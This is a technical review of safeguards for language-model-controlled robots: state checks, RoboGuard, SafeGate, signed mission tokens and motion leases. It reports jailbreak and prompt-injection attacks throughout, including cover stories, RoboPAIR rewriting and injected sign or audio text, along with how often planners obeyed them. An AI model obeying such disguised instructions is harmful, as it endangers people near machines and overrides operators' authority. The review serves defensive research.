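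They tested the defence in a simulator and on a small robot car. It cut the attack's average success rate from 83 per cent to about 20 per cent, and the robot still carried out ordinary commands about as accurately as before. The time from instruction to movement rose from under one second to 8 or 9 seconds. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but even a few seconds matter in a robot cell, because somebody can open a gate between the reviewer's approval and the arm's movement.

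Such a comparison would probably also catch honest mistakes in translation, such as the sign errors in Hofmann and colleagues' bench test. It offers little protection against a dishonest operator, who wants the robot to do exactly what the message asks. If the message asks for 1,000 mm/s for calibration and the command sets 1,000 mm/s, the two agree, and the reviewer should pass the command.

### What the reviewer should read

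Reviewing the plan does catch some problems that reviewing the request cannot. An operator may ask only for "the usual calibration", and the speed first appears when the planner fills in the details. A backdoor or a planted document can also change the plan after a filter has passed the operator's innocent message. The order of the steps matters too, because a plan that suspends an interlock and never restores it is suspicious, and the request may not reveal this.

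The reviewer adds less protection the more its mistakes overlap with the planner's. Suppose that disguised requests mislead each of them 20 times in 100. If their errors are independent, they fail together in 4 cases, but if the same requests mislead both, they fail together in all 20 and the reviewer adds nothing. Two language models that read the same message are unlikely to make independent errors, because they have learned from similar text and the reviewer is exposed to whatever made the claim convincing to the planner.

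PROTEA avoids part of this problem because its reviewer receives the actions, the surroundings and the history, but not the operator's message. A designer can easily undo that advantage. Zhang and colleagues, for example, have their model write a justification beside each command so that people can check its reasoning. If a reviewer also read those justifications, it would receive the sender's claims as restated by the planner.

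Withholding the message leaves the reviewer without a reason for the interlock's suspension, so it must either object to every suspension or let genuine and false ones through alike. If the reviewer sees the message, it has a stated reason but can't verify it without a separate source, such as a record of the approved job.

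## The view that rules should judge the action in the machine's current state

A checker can ignore the sender's reason for a request, so that it does not need to determine whether the reason is true. It tests the proposed action and the machine's current state against fixed rules and blocks the action if it breaks one. This state check produces the same result for a requested speed of 1,000 mm/s whether the sender describes the job as calibration, describes it as repair, or gives no reason.

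The argument for this view is that disguising an action changes only its description. A reviewer that relies on the description has to detect a lie, whereas a state check only has to determine whether the gate is open. The same check catches a planted instruction, a dropped minus sign and a request from an honest technician who has forgotten about the gate, because it uses only the speed and the gate position. It can also allow work that a filter for suspicious instructions would block, such as a fast calibration with the gate closed, without requiring proof that the calibration is real.

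*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice in process plants, adopts the same principle: "the answer is not the unit of safety; the proposed action is". Under this framework, an explanation may help an engineer trace a fault, but it can't override a failed check.

The proof by Taukoor and colleagues does not rule out that the planner could apply the rules itself if it also received the gate's position. In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such information helps. They independently varied whether the planner's prompt included the robots' skills, their current state and the rules for the job, and whether a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, checked each step before a robot carried it out.

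The extra information made the plans much better, but the rate of invalid dispatches stayed above 20 per cent. With the checking program, the rate fell to zero for both a simulated drone and ground vehicle team and a physical humanoid working with a four-legged robot. The tests involved planning errors and deliberately injected faults, not deceptive requests, so they support using a separate check but don't show how well it catches disguised instructions.

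Liu and colleagues also argue that no prompt could be enough, because some facts don't exist yet when the planner runs. In their search mission, the ground vehicle's destination isn't available until the drone finds the target. Similarly, a planner can verify that the gate is closed now but not that it will be closed when the arm moves, so the last check has to come immediately before the movement.

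### The guard-gate rule in temporal logic

The speed rule for the arm is short enough to write out in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time:

G(gate_open → speed ≤ 250)

- "gate_open" is true when the gate switch reports an open gate and false otherwise.
- "speed" is the arm's speed in millimetres per second, and ≤ means "at most".
- The arrow means "implies". A statement of the form A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. Here that means an open gate and an arm moving faster than 250 mm/s.
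- G stands for "globally". The statement in brackets must hold at every step of the run.

To test a command, the checker reads the gate switch, substitutes the requested speed for the current one, and works out whether the statement would still be true:

| Gate | Requested speed | gate_open | speed ≤ 250 | gate_open → speed ≤ 250 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1,000 mm/s | True | False | False | Deny |
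| Open | 200 mm/s | True | True | True | Allow |
| Closed | 1,000 mm/s | False | False | True | Allow |
| Closed | 200 mm/s | False | True | True | Allow |

The rule sets no speed limit when the gate is closed, so it permits 1,000 mm/s. The ordinary maximum of 1,500 mm/s needs a separate rule, G(speed ≤ 1500). Taukoor and colleagues' rule program tested commands against the state in this way and classified all 15 of their paired cases correctly, but the expected answers came from the same rules.

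A request to suspend the gate interlock doesn't break the speed rule, because suspending an interlock doesn't move the arm. The site needs a separate rule for that action. It might write G(suspend_interlock → power_off), which allows the suspension only when the arm has no power. For jobs that need power, it might instead write G(interlock_suspended → speed ≤ 250), which limits the arm's speed while the interlock is off, whoever commands the arm.

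Because G covers every step, the rule can be violated without a new command. Suppose the arm is moving at 1,000 mm/s behind a closed gate and somebody opens the gate. The state goes from the third row of the table to the first, but a checker that runs only when a command arrives would miss this. Detecting it requires a monitor that checks the gate throughout the movement. The arm would still need time to slow down, so a lock that keeps the gate shut until the arm is slow gives better protection than a monitor.

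A monitor that watches a program run can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at some definite point. *VIGIL* (2026), a runtime monitor for software agents, builds on this result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider. The guard-gate rule meets the condition, but a monitor can't enforce "every suspended interlock is eventually restored", written G(interlock_suspended → F interlock_restored) with F for "finally", because somebody might still restore the interlock however long it has been off. A site can make this rule enforceable by adding a deadline, or by limiting the arm's speed until the interlock is restored.

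### RoboGuard

Writing such rules for one arm and one gate is manageable. The main objection to fixed rules is that a mobile robot moving through offices and car parks meets hazards that nobody listed. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that addresses this by having a language model write the detailed rules for each scene.

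Before the robot starts work, an engineer gives RoboGuard a few general rules and a list of the functions the robot can perform. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. RoboGuard then works in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model receives the general rules and a map of the robot's surroundings. The map is a graph whose nodes are places and objects and whose links show which places the robot can reach. The model reasons through each rule and writes formulas for the present scene. For example, if region 1 is dangerous, the formula might be G(!goto(region_1)), which means the robot must never go there. RoboGuard joins all the formulas with "and" into a single specification.

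Ravichandran and colleagues call this model the "root-of-trust" model and do not give it the operator's message, so it never receives the claim that a job is maintenance. An attacker can still mislead the planner, but the planner does not help write the safety formulas.

The second stage is an ordinary program:

1. It translates the planner's proposed actions into the same logical vocabulary as the formulas.
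2. It turns the safety specification into an automaton, a machine with a finite set of states that moves from one to another with each action.
3. It runs the proposed actions through the automaton. If the last state is an accepting one, the plan satisfies the specification and RoboGuard returns it unchanged.
4. If not, RoboGuard returns the safety specification instead of the plan.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe this stage as control synthesis, which should keep as much of the user's plan as safety permits. But the algorithm they print only accepts the original plan or replaces it with the specification, and has no step that edits a single unsafe action. In the gate example, it would reject a plan that moves the arm too fast, and something else would have to produce the slower plan.

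They prove that any plan this stage returns will comply with the specification, regardless of what the planner proposed. This guarantee is useful, but it depends on the first stage writing the correct formula, because the second stage will also enforce a wrong one.

The tests used a planner based on GPT-4o and covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including entering a keep-out zone, blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. Each attack had 210 trials, with ten phrasings of each behaviour in each of three simulated environments. The strongest attack, RoboPAIR, automatically rewrites a request over several rounds until the planner complies.

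| Attack in simulation | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Same request inside a fixed cover story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, shown RoboGuard's decisions | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, shown RoboGuard's rules and map as well | Not applicable | 5.2% |

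The second row is the most relevant to disguised overrides. The planner refused nearly all the plain requests but obeyed most of them when they came with a false context. RoboGuard let through less than 1 per cent in both cases. The false context was a work of fiction, not a maintenance job, but the shielded model would not have received a false work order either.

RoboGuard also allowed all the safe tasks in simulation. Over 35 harmful requests to a physical Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. The robot still completed its safe tasks. Even if RoboGuard failed several per cent of the time, 35 attempts could easily produce no failures. In one physical trial, the attacker asked the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. When the robot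 detected somebody, the shielded model wrote a new formula and the program blocked the approach.

The safe tasks were mostly simple inspections, such as counting chairs or checking whether a door was closed. The results on these tasks show that RoboGuard doesn't refuse everything, but they give little evidence of how it handles legitimate maintenance, where a correct action may look dangerous.

Most of the remaining failures came from the first stage, where the model sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. Ravichandran and colleagues changed how the model worked in this stage and kept the second-stage program the same. When they stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the formulas, RoboPAIR's success rate in an office building rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. Adding more randomness to the model's output raised it further,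 to 25.7 per cent.

RoboGuard would need to be adapted for the guarded arm. Its formulas in these tests concern actions at places and contain no numerical speeds. A designer could add a function for fast movement and put the gate's position in the map, so that the shielded model would forbid the function while the gate was open. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of logic may not suit cases where the system's dynamics affect safety, as a heavy arm's stopping distance does. Huang and colleagues describe reachability analysis as an alternative for such cases. Engineers calculate in advance which states a machine can reach, and a filter removes any plan that would lead outside the safe ones.

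### SafeGate

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which also uses a language model to find hazards and a program to make the decision. But SafeGate runs before the planner starts, and it can request more information instead of accepting or rejecting a command.

This view's main ideas come from two international standards, ISO 12100 on the safety of machinery and ISO 13482 on personal care robots. ISO 12100 distinguishes a hazard, such as a sharp edge, from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to a hazard. A moving arm is a hazard even behind a closed gate, and opening the gate may create a hazardous situation.

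#### From the command to a decision

A language model receives the operator's command, a description of the scene, what is known about the person the robot is serving, and the robot's capabilities. It fills in a matrix of 12 cells. The three rows are levels of analysis: the task by itself, the task in this environment, and the task for this person. The four columns are kinds of hazard:

- Physical hazards injure people or damage objects.
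- Psychological hazards include fear, intimidation and invasion of privacy.
- Operational hazards arise when a task exceeds what the robot can safely do.
- Consequential hazards appear in the result of an action that looked safe. Obi and colleagues include the removal of safety barriers here, which is close to suspending an interlock.

For each hazard, the model records how severe it is, whether anything could prevent it, and a confidence level for the identification. It also lists missing information and marks the critical gaps.

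SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template from a human-written library. Each template lists the conditions that would prevent one class of hazard, with blanks for the objects involved. For the robot cell, an engineer might write a template for "powered movement near an open guard", with blanks for the machine, the gate and the speed limit. The published library covers homes, so a factory would have to write its own.

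A deterministic gate applies the following rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. If a severe hazard can't be prevented, reject the command. The example that Obi and colleagues give is throwing a knife at a person.
2. If it is unknown whether a severe hazard can be prevented, defer and ask the user.
3. If a hazard matches no template, defer until somebody adds one.
4. If critical information is missing, defer and ask for it.
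5. If the model was uncertain about a critical hazard, defer and ask.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

Deferral suits a request such as "run the gate test" when the scene description doesn't include the gate's position. But SafeGate sends its questions to the user and prompts the user to add the missing template. That is reasonable with an honest user in a home. In a factory, a dishonest operator could answer falsely or write a weak template, so the site would have to get the answer from a sensor and have a safety engineer write the template.

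#### The contract

An authorised task gets a contract, which SafeGate assembles from the matched templates by filling in the blanks. It contains three kinds of condition. In the gate example they might be:

| Part of the contract | When it applies | Possible condition for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | In every state | If the gate is open, speed is at most 250 mm/s |
| Guard | Before a particular action | Before switching to production speed, the gate is closed and its interlock is on |
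| Abort condition | Stops the task if it ever becomes true | A person is inside the cell while the arm is in production mode |

SafeGate gives the planner the contract as instructions in ordinary language, so that it can try to follow them. A program then steps through the finished plan without moving the robot and predicts the state after each action. It tests the conditions with Z3, a tool that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. If the calibration plan sets the speed to 1,000 mm/s with the gate open, the predicted state breaks the invariant. If the planner can't repair the plan within a limited number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the task.

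During execution, a monitor tests guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation stops the robot, and the planner can't restart the task by proposing another action. Because these tests happen between actions, the monitor as described would not detect a gate opened during a long movement until the movement had finished, so a conventional interlock would still have to stop the arm.

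#### What the tests found

Obi and colleagues used 230 safe, unsafe and ambiguous commands to test the part of SafeGate that runs before planning. They compared it with RoboGuard, SELP (a planner that derives logical constraints from the command) and two language models instructed to authorise, defer or reject commands.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
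| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with safety instructions | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with safety instructions | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

SafeGate accepted 77 of the 83 safe commands, deferred on four and rejected two. Like the two language models, it accepted no unsafe commands, but it blocked far fewer safe ones than they did. GPT-4o, the model on which SafeGate ran, deferred on nearly half the safe commands when used alone, so the added structure appears to have made the same model much more usable.

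SafeGate did less well on the ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask. It deferred on only 28.3 per cent of them, compared with 91.3 per cent for GPT-4o alone. Obi and colleagues say this part needs more work. The weakness matters for maintenance because a request to suspend a safeguard often leaves out the facts that would make the suspension safe.

The zero acceptance rate for unsafe commands comes from 100 cases. These weren't a random sample of all unsafe commands, and even if they had been, a true acceptance rate of up to about 3 per cent would be compatible with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level. Obi and colleagues also wrote the first version of the template library, so the templates may fit the benchmark better than they would fit commands from an unfamiliar site.

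The test that produced RoboGuard's 39 per cent measured something different from its developers' own tests, which produced 2.3 per cent. Ravichandran and colleagues attacked a robot with requests for behaviour that its general rules plainly covered. Many of Obi and colleagues' cases depend on missing information or later consequences, which a short list of general rules was poorly suited to handle.

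The simulation tests used 30 hazardous scenes in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors. In ten, harmless elements were dangerous together. In another ten, the command and scene omitted a fact needed to judge safety. In the last ten, the robot could do the task safely but would leave a hazard behind. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. Since every scene was hazardous, a system that refused all commands would have matched SafeGate's score, and the tests did not measure how often either system accepts benign tasks.

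Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results for the physical robot. The template library helped detect and stop unsafe commands, SafeGate requested new templates when it lacked one, and the invariants provided a "useful runtime shield". They give no counts of attempts, failures or benign tasks completed, so the evidence that SafeGate accepts legitimate work comes entirely from the 230 written commands.

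### How much still depends on a language model

RoboGuard and SafeGate both end in a deterministic check, but in each system a language model supplies part of what that check enforces. SafeGate's model takes the operator's command as one of its four inputs, so a disguised instruction can reach it directly, while RoboGuard's model never receives the operator's message.

If a maintenance story led SafeGate's model to report no hazards and no missing information, the gate would reach its last rule and authorise the command. The contract would also be empty, because SafeGate builds it from the reported hazards. The verifier and the monitor would run correctly but have nothing to enforce. A site could avoid an empty contract by adding a fixed set of conditions, such as the guard-gate rule, to every contract, whatever the model reports.

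RuleGraph, the system in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, uses language models for more of its steps. It splits a request into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans the rest. Language models write the safety rules for the scene, judge each part of the request, produce the plan and decide whether it follows the rules. A program checks only whether the plan is physically possible, for instance that the robot has a free hand before it picks something up.

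The planner has to explain how its plan avoids each harm, but RuleGraph removes one source of persuasion by withholding that explanation from the model that judges compliance. In tests with GPT-4o, no attack succeeded, either on RoboGuard's 70 harmful requests or on 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed legitimate steps with a harmful one. RuleGraph handled 83.5 per cent of the longer instructions correctly, compared with less than 20 per cent for each alternative, and completed all 40 purely safe ones. These results are strong for a system whose safety verdicts come from language models, so determinism is evidently not the only thing that helps.

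One of its examples comes close to a maintenance disguise. The robot was asked to move a carbon monoxide detector away from its power outlet, which would disable it. SafePlan, an earlier defence that screens the request and then generates conditions for the plan, accepted the request as a routine audit. The plan also passed SafePlan's final check, because none of the conditions protected the detector.

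RoboGuard failed on the same request for another reason. Its model wrote one formula that forbade switching the detector off but not moving it, and another that required the detector to end up on a closet shelf, where the attacker wanted it. A model shielded from the attacker's request seems unlikely to have chosen that shelf, so this re-run may not have reproduced the shielding exactly. In another case, the model's formula forbade turning an oven off when the danger was leaving it on. Every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in these tests did so because a formula was wrong.

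One remedy is to translate the rules before the robot is in use. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules into executable specifications. At run time, a program compares the live state and the proposed action with the specification, and passes, modifies or blocks the action. The translation needs only the written rule, so a site could do it once and have an engineer correct an inverted formula before any robot used it. The rules would no longer adapt to unforeseen scenes, but that seems a small loss for a fenced cell with a known gate and a known arm.

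ADMITBench keeps language models out of its main safety verdicts altogether. It is a method for evaluating advice, not a guard on a live machine. The model under test submits a record of the action it proposes, with the evidence, the checks already made and the authority it is working under. Fixed procedures then apply five gates:

- T0 checks that the record is complete and valid.
- T1 checks that the evidence is current and consistent with the plant's state.
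- T2 checks that the record deals with the relevant hazard.
- T3 checks that authority, procedure and preconditions permit the action.
- T4 checks the physical consequences, by simulation or by rule, over a period that the model can't shorten.

Let h_t be 1 if the record fails gate t and 0 if it passes. The record is ineligible whenever max(h₀, h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) = 1, so good marks elsewhere can't make up for a single failure as they could in an average. An ineligible record gets no overall score, so nobody can rank it above a safe but less useful proposal. Holding, verifying or escalating also counts as a valid action when the evidence is poor or the authority is insufficient.

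| System | What language models do | What fixed programs do | Does a model that judges safety read the operator's message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | Write formulas for the scene | Check the plan against the formulas | No |
| SafeGate | List hazards and missing facts | Authorise, defer or reject, then check the plan and its execution | Yes |
| RuleGraph | Write rules, split the request, plan and judge compliance | Check physical feasibility | Yes |
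| ADMITBench | Propose the action under test | Apply all five gates | No model judges eligibility |

ADMITBench has the least supporting evidence of the four. It is a white paper by Misra and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Refiant. It includes rule sets for two chemical processes, a cooled reactor and a distillation column, but reports no results for any model. Because people wrote the rules, a deterministic verdict can be wrong even though it is repeatable.

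ADMITBench covers authority as well as physical state. Each scenario sets the model's level of authority in advance, from giving advice to acting within fixed limits. Poor evidence or abnormal conditions can narrow that authority, but the model can't widen it by claiming that the job requires more. One distillation case tests this directly, and the correct response is to escalate to somebody with the necessary authority. However, ADMITBench has no procedure for establishing who sent a request or what that person may approve.

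## The view that authority must be proved outside the conversation

A state check can stop a dangerous movement, but it cannot show whether an authorised person requested it. A site can show this with a record that an authorised person creates and the language model cannot change. On this view, nothing said in the conversation creates permission. The planner may read that a supervisor has approved the calibration and propose a plan on that basis, but the program that releases the plan checks only the record.

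The main argument is that anyone can write an authority claim. Suppose 80 of every 100 approved maintenance requests mention the approval, and 95 of every 100 unapproved ones claim it, since a dishonest sender has more reason to bring it up. The claim is then slight evidence against approval. A digital signature is much better evidence, because only the approver holds the secret key needed to produce one. Somebody without the key can copy an old signature but can't make one for a new job.

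*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, traces direct prompt injection to one weakness: "a low-privilege source can behave like a high-privilege one". It lists signed prompts among the defences for keeping levels of authority apart. Some models refuse to act on a claimed identity, but a site that relied on this would have to retest it with every new model.

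### Identity, permission and physical safety

Authentication establishes who sent a request. Authorisation establishes what that sender may have done, on which machine and when. Neither shows that the movement is safe, and a request can pass any two of these tests and fail the third:

| Situation at the robot cell | Sender's identity proved? | Job permitted? | Movement safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician logs in and asks for a speed test that nobody approved, with the gate closed | Yes | No | Yes |
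| Somebody at an unlocked terminal asks for the next step of an approved job, with the gate closed | No | Yes | Yes |
| A technician logs in and asks for an approved fast test just after a colleague opens the gate | Yes | Yes | No |

Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, tested a check on the operator's permissions and a check on physical limits over 32 transfers by a simulated excavator. With only the permission check, no movement ended at a forbidden place, but 16 broke a speed limit or entered a zone reserved for a worker. With only the physical check, none of those 16 violations occurred, but 8 movements ended at forbidden places. With both checks, neither problem occurred.

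### The signed mission token

*AuthGuard-R*, which Saidattu Chepuri and Vikas Srivastava published in September 2026, applies this separation to robots that a language model controls. It addresses an attack that they call safety-compliant mission hijacking. A plan P counts as a successful attack when

X(P) × SA(P) × (1 − AA(P)) = 1

Each term is 1 or 0. X is 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, SA is 1 if every action passes the safety check, and AA is 1 if every action belongs to the mission that the operator authorised. In the paper's example, an operator sends a hospital robot to Station 101 with medicine, and a printed notice on the way redirects all packages to Station 103. The new route is safe, so it would pass a safety check.

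AuthGuard-R's answer is a signed mission token, which the operator creates before the robot starts:

1. The operator describes the job in ordinary words, and a program called the mission compiler turns the description into structured fields. It may use a language model to propose them.
2. Fixed checks test whether the fields are complete and valid. If an important one is ambiguous, the compiler asks the operator.
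3. The operator reviews the structured version and confirms it.
4. The compiler encodes the fields in one standard form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes. It signs the hash with the operator's key.

A language model can therefore help to write the mission, but its draft has no authority until the operator confirms it. The operator needs to check the draft carefully, because AuthGuard-R will enforce a mistake that the operator overlooks.

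Suppose a supervisor approves a calibration of arm 3 on Tuesday afternoon, with a technician inside the cell and the gate open. The token has 13 fields, which a site might fill in like this:

| Field | Value for the genuine job |
|---|---|
| Mission identifier | CAL-0417 |
| Robot | Arm 3 |
| Issuer | The maintenance supervisor |
| Task, in words | Calibrate the joint 2 position sensor |
| Actions | Move joint 2; read the sensor; suspend and restore the gate interlock |
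| Objects | Joint 2 and the interlock on gate 3 |
| Regions | Cell 3 |
| Limits | Speed at most 250 mm/s; interlock off for at most 20 minutes |
| State guards | The technician is holding down the enabling device |
| Expiry | Tuesday, 15:00 |
| Nonce | A random number that no other token uses |
| Approval policy | Two of three named supervisors must approve suspending the interlock |
| Version | 1 |

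The word "calibrate" appears only in the task description, which is there for people to read. Only the other fields determine what the arm may do.

The robot field ties the token to one machine, because a small service robot and a strong industrial arm may accept commands with the same names. The arm has to compare the field with an identity it stores securely, such as a device certificate, since an attacker could rewrite a name sent over the network.

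The expiry time and the nonce prevent replay, the reuse of an old token. AuthGuard-R also keeps a registry of which missions are active, completed, revoked or expired, and rejects a token whose mission has ended. The signature on an old token remains valid, so this protection depends entirely on the registry. If an engineer restored the registry from last week's backup, a mission that ended yesterday could become active again. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore recommend storage that can't return to an earlier state undetected.

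If the job changes, the supervisor has to sign a new version. The earlier version becomes invalid and the log links the two.

### Provenance labels

A provenance label records the channel through which a value entered the system. AuthGuard-R has eight labels: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory and model. Each field of the mission has its own list of labels, and only values with those labels may change it.

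An authenticated operator can create or update ordinary fields, and a supervisor can approve exceptional actions. Trusted sensors can update the machine's state, such as the gate's position. Text in camera images, speech near the robot and retrieved documents count only as observations. The language model can propose actions but cannot grant permission for them.

Labelling each value separately is more useful than giving the whole prompt one trust score, because a single prompt may contain a signed mission, the words on a sign and the model's own explanation. If a sign beside the cell gives a new speed limit of 1,000 mm/s, the planner may well treat it as valid and propose that speed. But the number is still labelled "camera", so it can't replace the 250 mm/s limit in the token.

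A label doesn't show whether the information is true. If a supervisor at the cell calls out a good change of plan, the change is labeled "audio" and has no effect until somebody signs it. Software outside the model also has to attach the labels, because the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found would make a planner's own report of where a value came from poor evidence.

### From a proposed action to a decision

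Planners propose actions as program code, function calls or free text, so a component called the normaliser first converts each proposal into a standard record of the action, object, places, numbers, tool and provenance labels. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the normaliser must reject the proposal or ask for clarification. It must not substitute the nearest match for an object it can't identify.

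AuthGuard-R then makes these checks in order:

1. The certificate and signature are valid.
2. The mission's fields are valid and it has not expired.
3. The registry lists the mission as active.
4. The robot is the one in the token.
5. The action falls within the mission in the robot's present state.
6. Enough people have approved the action.

AuthGuard-R rejects an action that fails any of the first five steps. If the action fails only the sixth, AuthGuard-R requests the missing approval.

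The number of approvals depends on a risk score ρ for the action in its present state. One person's approval is enough below a first threshold, two people must approve between the first and a second threshold, and t people from a group of n must approve above the second. Chepuri and Srivastava give disabling a safety interlock as an example of the highest tier. The score uses the standard record of the action, so describing a bypass as a sensor test doesn't lower it. Each high-risk approval also expires and covers only one action in one mission.

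AuthGuard-R records every decision in a log whose entries form a chain:

L_i = H(L_(i−1) ‖ record_i)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Each entry contains a hash of everything before it, so altering one entry changes all the later ones. An attacker could still delete the whole log and write a new one, so AuthGuard-R periodically signs the latest hash or stores it with a separate trusted service. Accident investigators could then link a movement to its mission, the mission's approvals and the sources of its values, which is impossible in the system Nagaraja and colleagues modelled.

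An authorised action must still pass the separate safety check. Chepuri and Srivastava don't specify which check to use, so a site could use RoboGuard or a simple rule about speed and the gate.

They also prove that the probability of an attacker getting an unauthorised action accepted is at most that of forging a signature plus that of finding two different missions with the same hash. Both are negligible with modern cryptography. But the proof assumes that the program comparing actions with the mission is correct, and the guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the normaliser and the sensors. A site is much more likely to suffer from an error in one of these than from a forged signature.

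### What the AuthGuard-R tests found

Chepuri and Srivastava tested whether planners would depart from a signed mission after reading an injected instruction, for example in camera text or an audio transcript. They used two small language models. One method of attack followed fixed templates, and in the other a second copy of the model revised the injection after seeing the planner's response.

| Planner | Attack | Trials in which the planner followed the injected change | Resulting actions blocked |
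|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 |

In the other 131 trials the planner produced no unauthorised action, so they do not count as successes for AuthGuard-R. The attacks most similar to the calibration message were attempts to raise a value, such as a speed or a force, above the mission's limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in 3 of 20 such trials and Qwen2.5 7B in all 20.

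A separate test used eleven hand-built attacks on the protocol and the mission's policy, including replaying a token, presenting it to another robot and evading the approval requirement. The actions were all designed to be physically safe, so a safety check alone let them through. AuthGuard-R blocked all eleven and accepted seven legitimate actions.

Chepuri and Srivastava call these results preliminary. The tests compared symbolic actions with tokens and did not move a robot, even in a simulator. A correct program should also get a perfect score, because the tests counted an action as an attack only if it departed from the token, and AuthGuard-R is designed to reject such actions. The result is good evidence that the program works as designed on these attacks, but it doesn't show how often tokens at a real site would permit too much.

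In one early test run, a mission was supposed to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but the token left out the battery condition, so AuthGuard-R accepted an unwanted return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, AuthGuard-R rejected the same action.

Seven legitimate actions are also too few to estimate the rate of false refusals. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 35 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

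### Permission tied to one motion

AuthGuard-R checks an action before it starts, but the permission may end during a long movement. An attacker may also be able to substitute a different movement between approval and dispatch. The October 2026 excavator study by Heydari Shahna and colleagues addresses both problems through what they call execution-bound authorisation.

1. The operator issues a contract listing permitted places, skills and limits, together with a permission that expires and that the operator can withdraw.
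2. The planner proposes a skill, a destination and a speed. A trusted program works out the complete motion, meaning the angles of the swing, boom, arm and bucket at every moment.
3. One check tests the motion against physical limits and another tests it against the operator's permissions. If both pass, a gateway issues a lease that the machine can use once. The lease contains hashes of the action, the exact motion, the machine's starting state and the contract.
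4. Just before dispatch, the gateway locks the permission records so that they can't change during the check. It compares all the hashes, checks the permission again and measures whether the joints have drifted. It then marks the lease as used and sends the approved motion.
5. While the machine moves, a monitor checks the permission and the joint angles every 10 milliseconds. If the permission has gone or the machine has strayed too far, the monitor requests a controlled stop. Starting again requires a new lease.

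For the guarded arm, a lease for a calibration at 200 mm/s could not release a calibration at 1,000 mm/s, even if both had the same name and destination, because their hashes differ.

The gateway allows the joints to drift by about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees, because machines don't hold perfectly still. In the tests with a full bucket, the joints had moved slightly before all 52 delayed dispatches, so a gateway that required an exact match would have refused every one.

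Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested the gateway on 552 attacks and 120 legitimate cases. It made no unauthorised dispatches and accepted all the legitimate cases. The attack total slightly overstates its success, since 48 of those attacks could not have caused an unauthorised dispatch under any of the designs compared. By comparison, 120 attacks got through a gateway that made the full checks at approval but at dispatch checked only that its token was genuine, unexpired and unused. These included substituted targets and requests whose permission the operator had withdrawn after approval.

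They also closed a dumping site while the simulated excavator was swinging a load towards it or tipping the load out:

| Response when permission ends | Most soil dropped in the closed site | Peak swing torque, as a share of the nominal limit | Swing back after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the approved motion | 1.23 m³ | Not measured | Not measured |
| Freeze at once | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 24.9° |
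| Controlled stop, curling the bucket back | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 0.05° |

No soil fell in the closed site with either kind of stop if the operator closed the site before tipping began. Once tipping had started, freezing dropped slightly less soil than the other kind of stop, but freezing during a swing overloaded the drive and threw the load back by almost 25 degrees. Withdrawing permission at the wrong moment can therefore create a new hazard, and a site has to plan both how and when the machine will stop.

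All of this was in simulation, which paused the excavator while the software calculated each controlled stop. The calculation took a median of 142 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at 1,000 mm/s would travel 142 mm before it began to slow down. A person in the cell would still need a faster safeguard, such as an interlock wired to the drive.

### Roles, overrides and second approvals

Industrial security standards separated identity from permission long before language models controlled robots. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), which engineers usually cite as IEC 62443-3-3, has one group of requirements for identification and authentication and another for "use control". Control Global's *IEC 62443 and zero trust* (2025) summarises the first group as keeping unauthorised users and devices out, and the second as defining what authorised ones may do.

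The requirement on authorisation, SR 2.1, belongs to the second group. In its basic form, the control system must check whether a user is entitled to an operation before allowing it. Four additions apply at higher security levels, which run from 1 to 4 and assume increasingly capable attackers:

| Addition to SR 2.1 | What the control system must support | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| All users | Permission checks for people, software processes and devices | Level 2 |
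| Roles | Authorised people can define which permissions each role has | Level 2 |
| Supervisor override | A supervisor can override a user's current permissions for a set time or sequence of events | Level 3 |
| Dual approval | Two people must approve an action that could seriously affect the industrial process | Level 4 |

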